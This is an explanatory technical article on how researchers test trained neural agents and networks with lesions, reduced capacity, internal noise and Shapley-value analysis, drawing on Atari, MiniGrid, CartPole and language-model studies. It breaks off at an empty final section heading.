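# Testing the robustness of trained neural agents with lesions, reduced capacity and internal noise

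## What is being tested when a trained agent is deliberately damaged?

A neural agent is an artificial neural network that receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives new information that depends partly on what it did. Such agents play games, steer robots and operate software. Researchers often test a trained agent by damaging it. They remove a part, shrink its memory, add random noise to its internal activity, or move it to conditions its training did not cover, and then measure how much worse it performs.

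People damage trained agents for two reasons that are easy to confuse: to learn what a part does, and to learn whether the agent will keep working when something goes wrong. If removing a part changes nothing, the agent can tolerate that loss, but the researcher has learned little about what the part does, because other parts may supply the same information. *Ingredients for robustness* (Ay, 2020), a mathematical treatment of systems that lose some of their inputs, makes the general point that a part may have had a role even if removing it leaves the system's function unchanged.

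### The parts of an agent

An agent runs in a loop, and at each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a map of the nearby squares in a game. An encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers. In many agents, a recurrent memory then combines this list with numbers carried over from the previous step, so earlier observations can affect what the agent does now. Further modules may process the result. Finally, the readout produces a score for each available action, which the agent uses to choose what to do. The environment responds with a new observation and, in many tasks, a reward. One run of the task is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

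The agent's architecture consists of its parts and their connections. Learning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit influences another, and these stay fixed after training. The network computes a new set of numbers, called activations, at every step. The activations between the input and the action form the agent's internal state, or latent state.

Damage to an agent is harder to interpret than damage to an image classifier, because an agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier's errors don't change the next image it receives. If a damaged agent turns left instead of right, it will see squares it would otherwise never have seen, and its later mistakes may be due as much to the unfamiliar surroundings as to the missing part.

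### What the damage changes, and when

Some perturbations leave the agent intact. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from reward, sorts these by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. A disturbance can change the observation or reward before it reaches the agent, the action after the agent chooses it but before it is carried out, or the rules of the environment. Altered rewards matter mainly while the agent is learning, because once its weights are frozen, an agent that does not take the reward as an input behaves the same whatever the reward is.

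Other perturbations act inside the agent. A lesion removes or silences a unit, a connection or a whole module. Researchers do this by setting weights to zero or by overwriting activations as the network runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining networks through interventions, lists the common replacements for an activation: zero, its average over many inputs, its own value plus random noise, or the value it takes on a different input. Capacity reduction keeps a component but shrinks it, for instance from four memory slots to two. Latent noise adds random values to the agent's internal state while it acts.

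The timing of the change matters as much as its location. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that most "ablation studies" in machine learning make the change before training. Designers train one network with a new component and another without it, usually to justify the component. Removing the component after training, with the other weights frozen, is a different experiment because the network can't learn a substitute, as a network trained without the component could.

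Hütten and colleagues damaged a trained copy of DETR, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. DETR's designers had removed every block of its encoder before training and lost only 3.9 percentage points of average precision. From such figures, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention layers would be the least sensitive of the main components. They then randomly zeroed 5, 15, 30 or 50% of the weights feeding those layers, with 100 random draws at each level. At 50%, the network lost 39 points on a measure of how well its boxes fit the objects and 29 points on a measure of correct labelling, the largest losses of any component they tested. The two experiments used different measures and did different damage, so their results are not directly comparable, but the failed prediction is a good reason not to infer the effect of one kind of ablation from the other.

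A third possibility is to perturb the network during training, for example by adding noise to its activations. This is usually meant to make the network more robust, and *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) distinguishes such attempts from tests, which examine a model that no longer changes. Pruning removes weights from a network, much as a lesion does, but its aim is to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Hütten and colleagues note that pruning methods usually remove weights without regard to which component they belong to.

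### Robustness as a relation with five blanks

Calling an agent "robust" leaves most of the claim unspecified. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which can be changed. The target is robust to the modifier if setting the modifier to any value within a given range, the domain, moves the target by no more than a given amount, the tolerance. The definition is causal because it concerns what would happen if someone intervened on the modifier, even if nobody does.

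The same idea applies to trained agents. A complete robustness claim states which behaviour stays above which level, under which family of perturbations, up to which dose, and on which tasks. The dose is the size of the perturbation, such as the share of units removed or the standard deviation of the noise. For example, a claim might state that the agent names the colour of an object correctly at least 75% of the time, under random noise in its memory with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, in short episodes in an empty room.

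Ay's analysis shows why a robustness claim must limit how much is removed and state which tasks the agent is tested on. No system can keep its function under every possible removal, except in trivial cases. A function that survives a removal on one input may also fail on another, so Ay measures the effect over a stated distribution of inputs, which for an agent means a stated set of tasks.

Some notation makes such claims easier to compare. Let J(d) be the agent's average performance at dose d, measured as return, accuracy or whatever fills the first blank, so that J(0) is the performance of the undamaged agent. A robustness claim then has the form

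J(d) ≥ ℓ for every dose d from 0 to d_max,

where ℓ is the required level and d_max the largest dose covered. The cost of the damage is the drop, J(0) − J(d). An agent that is right 90% of the time when intact and 70% of the time at some dose has a drop of 20 percentage points there. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines robustness for machine-learning systems in general along the same lines, as a measurement of the difference between a system's correctness before and after a perturbation.

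The drop is hard to interpret without J(0). An agent that picks at random among seven actions, one of which is right, scores about 14%. Noise in its memory will not noticeably lower that score, so its drop is close to zero even though the agent is useless. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under training conditions as a precondition for robustness.

Averaging raises a further difficulty. Imagine an agent with ten modules. The removal of any one of nine leaves its accuracy at 90%, and the removal of the tenth brings it to zero. Under the definition of Freiesleben and Grote, which covers every change in the domain, this agent fails any reasonable tolerance. The biologist Hiroaki Kitano's measure of robustness, which *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks* applies to simulated genetic circuits, gives a milder verdict. It weights the result under each perturbation p by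 the probability ψ(p) that p occurs:

R = ∫ ψ(p) D(p) dp,

where D(p) measures how well the system performs its function under p. If all ten removals are equally likely and D is simply the accuracy, the agent scores 81%. An average of this sort suits faults that strike at random. It is a poor guide where an opponent chooses the fault, or where a single failure is intolerable.

### From brain lesions to ablation

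The method is much older than neural networks. The French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities they lost. This offered a way to test Franz Gall's theory that different mental faculties sit in different brain regions. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, Flourens found that losing the cerebellum disturbed balance and coordination, while losing the cerebrum impaired movement and judgement. Small lesions produced no specific deficit, so he concluded that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the cerebrum. But his instruments could not make precise cuts, which may explain the negative finding better than the brain's organization does.

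*Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts another reason Gall was unconvinced. He argued that nobody could be certain a cut affected only the tissue removed, and that losing a function after damage to a part does not show that this part alone was responsible for it.

Lesions later helped to locate functions, as with Broca's area, but they are hard to interpret in human patients. *Structure–function relationships across scales* lists several reasons: the boundaries of a lesion are often unclear, the brain may reorganise itself to compensate, and doctors often have no measurements from before the injury. These problems are largely avoidable in trained networks, because a researcher can silence exactly the chosen units, freeze the remaining weights to prevent relearning, and run an intact copy on the same episodes. However, Gall's objection about sole responsibility still applies to trained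 networks.

Engineers separately developed fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce errors into a working system to see whether it still works. These errors usually imitate ones they expect in service. Neural networks have such faults too. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that a model's weights can change slightly when engineers install it on its target hardware, and that even slight changes can harm its behaviour.

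The word "ablation" came into computing from biology and surgery. Hütten and colleagues trace its use there to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who in 1975 proposed it for speech-understanding programs built from many separate sources of knowledge. Although people had designed every part of these programs, nobody could tell how much each part contributed, and removing parts was a practical way to find out. The proposal assumed that a program would still run with a part missing. Many AI programs of the period stopped working when a part was removed, in which case researchers could replace the part with a cruder one.

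As machine learning grew, the word "ablation" was increasingly used for comparisons between separately trained designs. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) returned to the neuroscientist's procedure and damaged networks that had already learned. The 2019 paper found that some single units mattered for a network's overall performance, while others mattered only for recognising one class.

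### One family of agents under several kinds of damage

Most studies of damaged networks apply only one kind of perturbation, and they use different networks and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) applies lesions, capacity reductions, latent noise and changed conditions to one family of small agents. Phua built the agents to test theories of consciousness, but readers can treat the experiments as a study of robustness without accepting those theories.

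The agents act in MiniGrid, a simple two-dimensional grid world. Each agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares, with three numbers per square for the type of object, its colour and its state. It chooses among seven actions, such as moving forward, turning or picking something up. All the agents use the same encoder design, a small convolutional network that turns the view into 151 numbers, but they differ in what comes after the encoder.

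| Agent | Parts after the encoder | What the action readout receives |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | None; no memory | The encoded current observation |
| A1 | A recurrent memory of 64 units | The state of those units |
| B1 | A recurrent memory and a workspace of 4 slots, each holding 16 numbers | The contents of all slots |
| B2 | Everything in B1, and a self-model | The workspace or the self-model's output, depending on the experiment |

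A workspace is a small shared memory that some parts of an agent write to and others read from. B1 writes each new entry into the first empty of four slots, or overwrites a fixed slot if all are full. The self-model in B2 takes in 89 numbers that describe the agent's own condition: 64 from the recurrent memory, 16 that summarise the workspace, the 7 action scores and 2 measures of uncertainty. It never receives the observation directly. It computes a summary from these numbers, and a separate readout uses only that summary to rate how confident the agent is in its decision.

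Phua used two main tasks, with episodes of at most 32 steps. In the wagering task, an agent sees a brief, noisy cue of one of two types and moves to one of two zones to report which type it saw. On half of the trials it must also give a confidence between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which gains a point if the decision was right and loses a point if it was wrong. A lower value earns nothing. In the dual task, an agent in an empty room sees two cues, a colour and an object type, and must remember both while it moves around. It reports the colour at a first signal and the object type at a later one. Phua wired this task so that the cues reach an agent only through the workspace. A0 and A1 have no workspace, so they never receive the cues. Their scores can serve as a floor but don't measure how well an ordinary recurrent memory would do.

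Phua wrote a solver with perfect knowledge of the rules and trained each agent to match the solver's choice of action at every step, a method known as behaviour cloning. Phua used this method instead of trial and error so that problems with reward learning, such as poor exploration, would not obscure the comparison between architectures. Training lasted 4,000 episodes for the lesion and capacity experiments and 8,000 for the noise experiment. After training, the agents act without the solver.

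The main comparisons use 20 seeds per condition, and some of the finer measurements use 5. A seed is one independently trained copy of an agent, named after the random number that starts its training, and Phua treats each copy as a single observation. Phua excluded copies that matched the solver on 95% or less of the steps in fresh episodes. A copy could get every cue report wrong and still pass this test, because the steps that require a report make up only about 3% of the dual task. Phua gave those steps extra weight in training for this reason, and also measured the accuracy of the reports separately, which is the better guide to whether an agent had learned the task.

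B2 also received a training signal that B1 did not. In the lesion and noise experiments, Phua trained B2's confidence rating at each report step to predict whether the agent's own intended answer was correct. B2 therefore differs from B1 in both its parts and its training, and either could explain a difference in how the two agents respond to damage.

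## How is a lesion made, and what does the resulting loss show?

A lesion test compares a trained agent with a copy that lacks one part. In Phua's experiment, that part is B2's self-model. The same trained network performs the wagering task once intact and once with the self-model's output set to zero. Silencing a part takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to choose a fair comparison for the damaged agent and to work out what a difference in score means.

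### The steps of a lesion test

The researcher first chooses a target. This is easy in B2, because its self-model is a separate module with known inputs and outputs. Most networks have no labelled parts, so researchers look for targets in the activity or the weights. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari video games and selected units whose average activation exceeded 0.01.

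A more selective method is to estimate each unit's effect on the output, as Han, Andreas and colleagues did in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each unit the score

a = (z − z′) × g,

where z is the unit's activation on the original problem, z′ is its activation on the alternative, and g is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes with that activation. A unit scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two problems and its response affects the answer. For each task, the main lesions covered the top 0.1% of the units with positive scores.

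Researchers can also look for whole groups of units. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small agents in MiniGrid, the grid world that Phua also used, and penalised connections between distant units. The penalty pushed the networks to split into modules, which an algorithm then identified from the connections and from correlations in activity. Agents that had to avoid moving obstacles developed separate modules for movement along each axis. To measure how separate a module was, Soligo and colleagues divided the total strength of its internal connections by the total strength of all its connections, internal and external. A value of 1 means that the module has no external connections, so a lesion of it cuts no connections shared with another module. The penalty moderately reduced the agents' return, and an agent trained under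 it may be organised differently from one trained without it.

After silencing the target, the researcher reruns the agent with its weights frozen. Ideally, the intact and lesioned copies face the same starting positions and random events, so that chance does not cause differences in their performance. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, tested 240 small networks this way, using each as its own control and running it for 50 episodes under each condition.

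The drop from the intact score mixes the effect of losing this particular part with the effect of losing any part of that size. To separate them, the researcher also lesions random targets with the same number of units. If J_T is the score after the lesion of the target and J_C is the average score after the control lesions, the loss specific to the target is

J_C − J_T.

Suppose an agent scores 90% when intact, 60% after the target is lesioned, and 65% after random lesions of equal size. Lesioning the target lowers the score by 30 percentage points, but only 5 of those points are specific to the target.

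Lesions need to be the same size for a fair comparison, because a large enough lesion does harm almost anywhere. In a model with 32 billion parameters, Han and colleagues silenced the top 0.05% of units for a task and lowered accuracy on related tasks by 15.0 points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, 16.6 points, when they silenced a hundred times as many units, the top 5% for tasks of a different kind.

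However, random targets can be too easy a comparison if much of the network is idle. One of Norton's Pong agents used only 5 of the 64 units in a layer. About two-thirds of random draws of five units would miss all of the active ones, so silencing almost any active unit would seem unusually harmful by comparison. A more demanding control silences units that are equally important for something else. Han and colleagues sorted 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and silenced equal shares of the units important for each task. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. They never scored a lesion on the task they had used to select the units, because a loss there was expected.

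### What should replace the missing activity?

A silenced unit still passes a number to later units, and the researcher has to choose that number. Later units process a zero like any other value. If a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, later units have adjusted to that level during training, and a sudden zero may drive them into a state they have never been in. Performance can then fall even if the variation between 4 and 6 carried no useful information.

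Replacing the activation with its average, here 5, keeps the unit's usual contribution and removes only the variation. This works less well for a unit that switches between 0 and 10, because its average is a value it never takes. An activation borrowed from another input is a value the unit does take, although it may never have occurred together with the other units' current activations. If the other input calls for a different answer, the borrowed value also pushes the network towards that answer, rather than only removing information.

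Han and colleagues object to using zeros for this reason, and in their main experiments they took each replacement activation from the alternative version of the problem. They then repeated the experiment in the 32-billion-parameter model with all three replacements. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks of the same kind and then on tasks of a different kind.

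| Units important for | Value from the alternative problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods support the conclusion that the selected units matter mainly for tasks of their own kind, but the size of the effect varies widely. Borrowed values reduce accuracy two to eight times as much as averages or zeros do, presumably because they add misleading information as well as removing useful information. Zeros reduce accuracy most on language, while the other two replacements reduce it most on formal reasoning. A statement such as "these units account for 20 points of accuracy" therefore means little without the replacement value.

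The table only weakly supports the worry that zeros do extra harm because they are unfamiliar values to the network. Zeros did more harm than averages for language and physical reasoning, and less for the other two. On unrelated tasks, where harm from unfamiliar values should be clearest, the two methods did almost the same amount of harm. But these lesions affected a very small share of a very large network, and zeroing most of a layer in a small agent is a much bigger disturbance.

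One of Norton's results shows how the choice of the value a unit is set to can matter. An agent that played Pong at expert level had three active units in the layer under study. The activity of one hardly differed between moments when the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still, yet setting it to zero cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21. Norton explains this by saying that the unit encodes value, the agent's estimate of its future reward. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in PPO, the training method Norton used, the value estimate guides learning but the finished agent does not use it to choose actions. The unit must have affected the action scores in some other way. Perhaps its usual level acted as a constant offset that zeroing removed, or perhaps it mattered only in combination with the other two units. Setting the unit to its average would help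 to decide between these possibilities, because the score should recover if only the offset mattered.

### The self-model lesion

Phua measured two outcomes of the lesion. The first was decision accuracy, which psychologists call type-1 performance. Averaged over 20 seeds, it was 88.5% in the intact agents and 88.2% in those without the self-model. The second was how well the agents' confidence ratings separated correct decisions from wrong ones, a measure of what psychologists call type-2 performance.

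Phua measured the latter with the type-2 AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve comes from trying every possible confidence threshold and plotting the share of correct trials above it against the share of incorrect trials above it. The area has a simpler interpretation. Pick one correct trial and one incorrect trial at random, and let c₊ and c₋ be the agent's confidence in each. Then

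AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋).

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct decision received a higher rating than every wrong one, while guessing would give 0.5. Suppose an agent rates three correct decisions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct decision with a wrong one, and the correct decision has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

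The intact agents averaged 0.92, but without the self-model all 20 scored exactly 0.50. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas can respond correctly to things they say they don't see.

The wiring made both results unavoidable, whatever the self-model had learned. The confidence readout's only input is the self-model's output, so when that output is zero on every trial, the rating must be the same every time (about 0.54 in these agents). With a constant rating, the first term in the formula is 0 and the second is ½, so the result is always 0.50.

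The lesion could not affect accuracy either. For this experiment Phua used agents whose action readout takes its input directly from the workspace, so the self-model's output never reaches the decision. The 0.3-point difference presumably comes from chance variation between the two runs. The lesion confirms that the software had the connections Phua intended, which is worth checking, but it does not show what confidence requires.

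Phua also replaced the self-model's summary with random noise, or shuffled it, and the score again fell to about 0.50. These controls rule out the zeros as the cause. But neither noise nor a summary from a different moment contains information about whether a decision was right. The readout had no other source of that information, so it could not have done better than chance with either.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on the measure. AUROC uses only the order of the ratings, while the wagering task uses only whether a rating exceeds 0.5. A lesioned agent with a constant confidence of 0.54 bets on every trial. If it is right 88.2% of the time, it gains 0.882 − 0.118, or about 0.76 points per trial. An agent with the same accuracy that bet only when it was right would gain about 0.88. Completely losing the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones therefore lowers the score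 by at most 0.12 points per trial, because the agent is wrong on only 11.8% of trials.

Another of Phua's controls could have turned out differently. Phua left the self-model in place and removed the workspace. The self-model still received its other inputs, including the state of the recurrent memory, and might have used them to produce a rating that was worth something. It did not. The AUROC fell to 0.492, from 0.856 in the same agents with the workspace intact. (This baseline is lower than 0.92 because a few agents made no errors at all. AUROC is undefined without errors, and for this comparison Phua gave those agents a score of 0.5.)

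This result shows that the trained self-model could not produce useful ratings without the workspace, but the recurrent memory may still have held the necessary information. The self-model had learned to combine its inputs while the workspace was working, and it had no chance to adapt to an empty one. A self-model trained without a workspace might have learned to use information in the recurrent memory that this one never learned to use.

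Phua had also wondered whether a self-model with nothing to monitor would become overconfident, and concludes from the low AUROC that it did not. The betting behaviour is better evidence, because AUROC does not measure the overall level of confidence. The agents became a little more cautious, declining to bet on 13.6% of trials, up from 4.4%. They still bet on about 86% of trials, based on ratings that no longer distinguished right from wrong.

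### A score that needed no information

An unchanged score after a lesion doesn't show that the agent can cope with the loss, because the agent may not have relied on what was removed. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Pressing "up" at every moment, regardless of the traffic, earns about 65% of the best score. Norton found that several agents had learned to do this.

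Norton's lesion removed every active unit from a layer that all visual information had to pass through. In Pong, every agent then scored −21, the worst possible score. One Freeway agent had four active units and scored 22.0 points before the lesion and 21.9 after it. Another had no active units in that layer even before the lesion and scored 21.1, because the fixed constants in its later layers were enough to select "up" every time. These Freeway agents would pass any test of tolerance to visual damage because they do not use visual information.

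Two other agents with the same kind of network fell from about 21 points to zero when they lost their active units. Norton counts these as agents that depended on the information in those units, but the units may have supplied only a constant bias towards "up". Neither agent scored more than the 21 or 22 points that come from always moving up, so there is no sign that looking at the road had helped them. Once the layer is silent, the readout receives an almost constant input and the agent repeats a single action, which scores about 22 if it is "up" and nothing otherwise.

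Another lesion of one of these two agents fits this explanation. Removing the active units of the next layer also cuts off the visual information, yet the agent then scored 22.4 points, slightly more than the 20.8 it scored intact. As with the Pong unit, replacing the activations with their averages would be a better test, because it would preserve the units' constant effect on later layers and remove only the variation.

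The score of an agent that ignores its input is therefore a useful baseline for any lesion test. Another Freeway agent, whose whole network had been free to learn, scored 30 to 31 points intact and zero after the same lesion. It must have made some use of the traffic, since its intact score was well above the 22 points an agent gets by always moving up. But the drop of about 30 points overstates the benefit of seeing the traffic, because an agent that saw nothing and kept moving up would have scored only 8 or 9 points lower.

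### A loss without a lost message

Conversely, if an agent does worse without a module, it doesn't necessarily follow that the module was computing something and passing it on. Ramavarapu and colleagues tested this inference in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do, and in a simplified version without pulses. The networks learned CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The return is the number of steps the pole stays up.

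Each network had a controller module that received the observation, one module for each of the two actions, and two "latent" modules meant to hold internal state. The controller sent signals directly to the action modules and to the latent modules. In some designs the latent modules could influence the action modules, but the design that Ramavarapu and colleagues call full modularity prevented this by having no connections between the latent and action modules.

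The experimenters damaged the latent modules in two ways. In one test they cut the modules' outgoing connections and kept every other connection at the same strength, so the action modules still received the same input from the controller. In the other they removed the latent modules. Each unit in these networks divides a fixed total output among its targets, so removing the modules strengthened the controller's signals to the action modules.

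Cutting the latent modules' outputs mostly did little harm. With full modularity it had no effect, which followed from the wiring. In two of the other groups of networks, the median return rose by 47 and 38 steps, which suggests that the latent modules had been interfering with the choice of action. Removing the modules lowered the median return in all twelve groups, by 31 to 287 steps.

In the fully modular networks, the latent modules could not pass any information to the action modules, yet removing them from the version without pulses reduced performance by a median of 254 steps, from an average of about 480. The latent modules had been absorbing part of the controller's output. Across all the designs, the action modules received between 8 and 49% of that output before the removal and between 57 and 80% after it. The trained weights suited the weaker signal, so performance fell when the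 removal strengthened it.

A further lesion confirmed that the useful information ran through the direct connections from the controller to the action modules. When Ramavarapu and colleagues cut these connections and kept the latent route, returns fell to between 10 and 32 steps, compared with about 23 for an agent that acts at random.

Which of the two lesions is right depends on the question. Testing whether the network will survive the failure of a module requires the lesion that matches how the hardware fails. If a failed module stops drawing on the controller and the signals are redistributed, the large losses are the relevant ones. To find out what the module computes, one needs the lesion that holds the rest of the network's input steady. In most of these networks, that lesion shows that the module computed nothing the policy needed.

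### Needed for acting, or needed for learning?

All the lesions described so far in this section were made after training. The DETR experiments suggested that training a network without a part can do either more or less damage than removing the part afterwards. Some parts matter only for learning, such as the readout that estimates value in Norton's agents. PPO needs those estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but deleting the readout from a trained agent does not change the agent's actions.

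A trained agent can rely on a part that it could have learned to do without. Suppose two units in a controller each supply half the force needed to hold an object in place. Removing one after training halves the force, but if it is removed before training, the other can learn to supply the full amount. The first experiment shows that the trained controller depends on the unit, and the second shows that training could have avoided this dependence.

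Mallik and Ching (2025), in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers*, study controllers of this kind on a larger scale. Their networks control a moving mass and a pendulum balanced on a cart. The activities of n units form a vector x, which a matrix B converts into a push Bx with m components. Because m is smaller than n, many patterns of activity produce the same push. If one unit is lost, the others can usually still produce every push the task requires, provided the weights are right. After each episode, the network improves its weights by using the data to estimate how well its current behaviour will perform in the long run.

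Mallik and Ching removed the contribution of some units before, during or after learning, and report that the network adjusts and can still perform the task. Removal before learning shows whether the remaining units are enough to learn the task. Removal during learning shows whether the network can adapt when its weights are already partly trained. Removal after learning shows whether the trained network tolerates the loss, but only if its weights then stay fixed. If they keep changing, the test also measures relearning.

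These networks could still adjust to a lesion with their weights fixed. At each step the units receive the position and velocity of the object they control and change their activity in response. If a lesion makes the push too weak, the object stays away from its target, and the remaining units can keep increasing their activity until it moves. This compensation happens within an episode and requires no learning. It is a useful kind of robustness, but it comes from feedback through the environment, so a test that presented the network with a fixed list of inputs would miss it.

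Lesions made early in training can be uninformative, because the agent's score may have little room to fall. Norton saved copies of three Pong agents at intervals during training and removed the active units from each copy. Every lesioned copy scored −21, including the earliest, saved after 5 million steps. Norton concludes that the agents depended on those units well before their play improved. But at 5 million steps the intact agents still played no better than chance. A lesion could not have lowered their scores, so the −21 is not evidence that they depended on those units at that stage. Other measurements do suggest that the set of active units settled early. The number of active units stopped changing after 15 to 30 million steps, while the agents did not begin to outscore their opponent until 50 to 135 million steps.

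The same distinction applies to Phua's self-model lesion, which Phua presents as evidence that accurate confidence judgements require a self-model. The lesion shows that the trained B2 agents need their self-model to make these judgements, but not that an agent needs one to learn them. To test that, one would have to train agents without a self-model, for example by connecting B1's confidence readout directly to the workspace and giving it the same training signal that B2 received.

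One of Phua's controls suggests that such agents might do fairly well. Phua compared the self-model's summary with one produced by principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, regardless of whether a decision was right. The self-model's summary predicted correctness better, but only by about 5% in AUROC. Much of the information behind B2's confidence therefore seems to have been available without a module trained to extract it.

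## Why can removing one part at a time give the wrong answer?

A single lesion measures what a part contributes while every other part is working. The same part may matter more, matter less or do harm once another part has failed. A spare, for example, contributes nothing until the part it duplicates is gone, so a researcher who restores each part before removing the next will see no effect from removing the spare.

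### A small lesion that harms and a larger one that doesn't

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found a stranger case in a network small enough to damage exhaustively. Their agent played the Atari game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and avoids their fire. A separate network compressed each frame to six numbers. The agent's network received the numbers from two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the shots are moving. It had one output for each of six actions. An evolutionary algorithm produced its wiring by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best of 128 candidate networks. The network Fakhar and Hilgetag chose had 19 neurons and 51 connections.

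This agent scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a human. It played poorly, but it did use what was on the screen, because its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it random numbers instead of the game. When they shuffled its weights, its score fell to 129.

They then cut each connection in turn, and removed each neuron in turn by cutting all of its connections. They kept the remaining weights frozen and had each damaged network play 8,192 games. The most harmful lesion cut a single connection, which feeds neuron 0's output back into neuron 0. Yet removing neuron 0, which cut that connection and the neuron's 10 others, did almost no harm.

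This happens because of neuron 0, the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop pushes its activity back down when it becomes active. Neuron 4, the output for one of the agent's most frequent actions, depends heavily on input neuron −1. The two inputs tend to move in opposite directions, so neuron 4 weakens just when input −4 is pushing neuron 0 up. Without the loop to keep it low, neuron 0 wins the competition between outputs too often, and the agent stands still while the aliens shoot at it.

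Cutting the connection from input −4 as well restores the score, because nothing then drives neuron 0 and the loop has nothing to suppress. Removing the whole neuron works for the same reason. Evolution had kept a harmful connection and added the loop to cancel its effect, when deleting the connection would have been simpler.

The single lesions correctly showed that this agent survives the loss of neuron 0 but not the loss of the loop. It would be a mistake to conclude that neuron 0 contains nothing the agent depends on, or that the connection from input −4 is harmless under all conditions. Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities, but this would not have caught the mistake. The lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lose the agent the most points. Such agreement would normally increase confidence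 in a ranking, but both measurements came from the same single lesions and missed the same effects.

Neuroscientists have known of similar cases since the 1960s, when J. M. Sprague studied visually guided behaviour in cats. In the Sprague effect, one brain lesion causes a deficit and a second lesion elsewhere partly or fully reverses it. One theory is that the first lesion frees a competing region from inhibition and the second removes that region. The Space Invaders network could not reorganise itself after damage as a living brain can, so competition and inhibition are enough to produce the effect.

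### Sharing out the score

To catch such cases, a researcher must remove parts in combination and then summarise a very large number of results. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* had introduced it for lesions in 2004, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

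Let v(S) be the network's average score when only the parts in the set S are intact. Start with every part removed and restore them one by one in some order. Each part is credited with the change in score at the moment of its return, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the parts restored before part i. The Shapley value of part i is its average credit over all n! possible orders of the n parts:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

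Two interchangeable parts receive equal values, and a part that never changes the score receives zero. The values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact network minus the score with all of them removed.

A simplified version of the Space Invaders circuit shows how this works. Here, a is the loop, b is the connection from input −4, and the rest of the network stays intact. The scores below are illustrative, except for the intact network's score of 337.

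| Connections intact | Score |
|---|---|
| a and b | 337 |
| a only | 337 |
| b only | 150 |
| Neither | 337 |

Starting from the top row, removing a alone lowers the score by 187 points, and removing b alone doesn't change it. The Shapley values average each connection's credit over the two orders in which the connections can be restored. If a is restored first, the score stays at 337 and both connections get zero credit. If b is restored first, the score drops from 337 to 150, and restoring a brings it back to 337, so b's credit is −187 and a's is +187. The averages are +93.5 for a and −93.5 for b. They add up to zero, as they should, because the agent scores the same with both connections as with neither.

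The measured values followed the same pattern. The loop had a large positive value, and the connection from input −4 had a large negative one. Among whole neurons, neuron 0 moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

The Shapley value averages a part's effect over networks with many different kinds of damage, most of which have lost far more than one part. When 51 connections are restored in random order, an average of 25 others are still missing when a given connection is restored. A part can therefore have a negative value even if removing it would not improve the intact agent. In the example, removing b alone changes nothing. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent can survive two or three failures needs the scores for those failures, because the average can obscure them.

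Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also measured how pairs of connections interact. They took the value of the two connections treated as one part, and subtracted the value that each has when the other is missing. In the example, the pair has a value of 0, a without b has a value of 0, and b without a has a value of −187, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − (−187) = +187. The real pair had the strongest positive interaction in the network. The interaction is negative when two connections are spares for each other. If either one alone is enough for a score of 337 and the agent scores 0 with neither, the interaction is 337 − 337 − 337 = −337. Each spare has a Shapley value of 168.5, although removing either one alone does not lower the score.

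### The cost of combinations, and what they leave out

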